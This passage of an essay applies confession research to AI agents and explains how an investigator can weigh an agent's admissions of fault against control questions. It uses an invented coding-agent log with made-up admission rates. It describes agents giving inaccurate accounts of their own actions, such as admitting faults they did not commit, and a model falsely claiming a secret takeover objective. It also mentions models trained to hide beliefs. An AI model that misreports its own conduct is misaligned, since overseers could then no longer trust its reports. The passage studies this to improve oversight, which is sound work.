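The agents' bias was smaller than people's, but not clearly fairer. Among people, the cautious partner accepted much less than half of the blame, which is partly fair because the safer choice had made an attack less likely. Among the agents, it was mainly the bolder partner that took less blame than credit, which is harder to justify because its choice had made the attack more likely.

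The agents also split responsibility evenly in 74% of their ratings, which left little room for any bias to appear. A single older model, Llama 3.3 70B, played all 800 agents, with instructions that made some cautious and others bold, so the study was more like interviewing one person 800 times in different roles than interviewing 800 people. That model also admitted to traits it did not have far more often than two newer models did, so it may be a poor guide to how current models divide blame.

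### Testing what an admission is worth

An investigator can measure how much a model's admissions mean by asking it about faults whose cause is already known. Cooney and colleagues did something similar when they tested lie detectors. They trained models to hide a belief about whether the user was male or female, then asked about that belief and about traits on which the models had no hidden belief, such as the user's age or hair colour. The Llama model with a real hidden objective shows why such controls are needed, because it also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world.

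Suppose a coding agent has worked on a project with a second agent, and the log shows who did what in three cases. An investigator restores the conversation as it stood at the end of the job, asks one question, records the answer and discards the session. She does this 100 times for each question. The questions are worded identically except for the fault named. The percentages are invented.

| Question to the agent | What the log records | Sessions with an admission |
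|---|---|---|
| Did you delete the test folder? | It did | 90% |
| Did you overwrite the settings file? | Nobody did | 60% |
| Did you change the database password? | The second agent did | 75% |

Taken alone, the 90% looks like evidence of an honest agent. But the agent also admits to something that never happened in 60% of sessions. The value of an admission depends on the ratio between the two rates:

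odds after an admission = odds before × (admission rate for real faults / admission rate for invented faults)

Suppose the investigator cannot tell from the log whether the agent caused a fourth fault, and she thinks both possibilities equally likely. An admission multiplies the even odds by 90/60, or 1.5, making them 3 to 2, so her confidence that the agent caused the fault rises only from 50% to 60%. If she had put the chance at 10% beforehand, an admission would raise it to about 14%. This ratio is the same measure as Rassin and Israëls' diagnostic value, and 1.5 is lower than the value for any of the four approaches to the students accused of cheating.

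A denial from this agent would be more informative. The agent denies 10% of real faults and 40% of invented ones, so a denial lowers the chance that it caused the fault from 50% to 20%.

The third question tests whether the agent knows who did what. An agent can reject an invented fault by noticing that nothing went wrong, but that isn't enough to reject a fault the second agent caused. This agent admits to the second agent's faults 75% of the time, so it seems to take the blame for much of what goes wrong around it. If the investigator already knows that one of the two agents caused the fourth fault, the relevant ratio is 90/75, and an admission changes even odds only to 6 to 5.

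The invented faults should be as plausible as the real ones, and the investigator should ask about several of each, because one odd question can distort a rate. The model should have no better record of the control faults than of the disputed one, so she may have to remove some log lines from its input while keeping them for herself. She should also reverse the wording of half the questions, so that "no" sometimes means an admission. With 20 sessions per question, a measured gap of 30 percentage points could reflect a true gap of about 5 to 55 points. With 100 sessions, the range narrows to about 19 to 41.

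Repeated answers to the disputed question are not independent evidence. If the agent admits the fault in ten sessions, the investigator can't multiply the odds by 1.5 ten times, because whatever inclines this model to admit things affects every session. She can compare its admission rate for the disputed fault with its rates for the known ones.

None of this is possible with a captain, because the first interview changes him. He learns what the investigator suspects, rehearses his account by giving it, and may feel bound by it the next day. By then he may also have talked to a lawyer or the first officer. Psychologists get around this by questioning different people in different ways, as Kassin and Kiechel did with their four groups, but the result is a rate among students, which doesn't show how the questions affected one captain's account. The control question would also be risky, because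 a captain accused of an invented fault might go home believing he had committed it, whereas a model's session can be thrown away.
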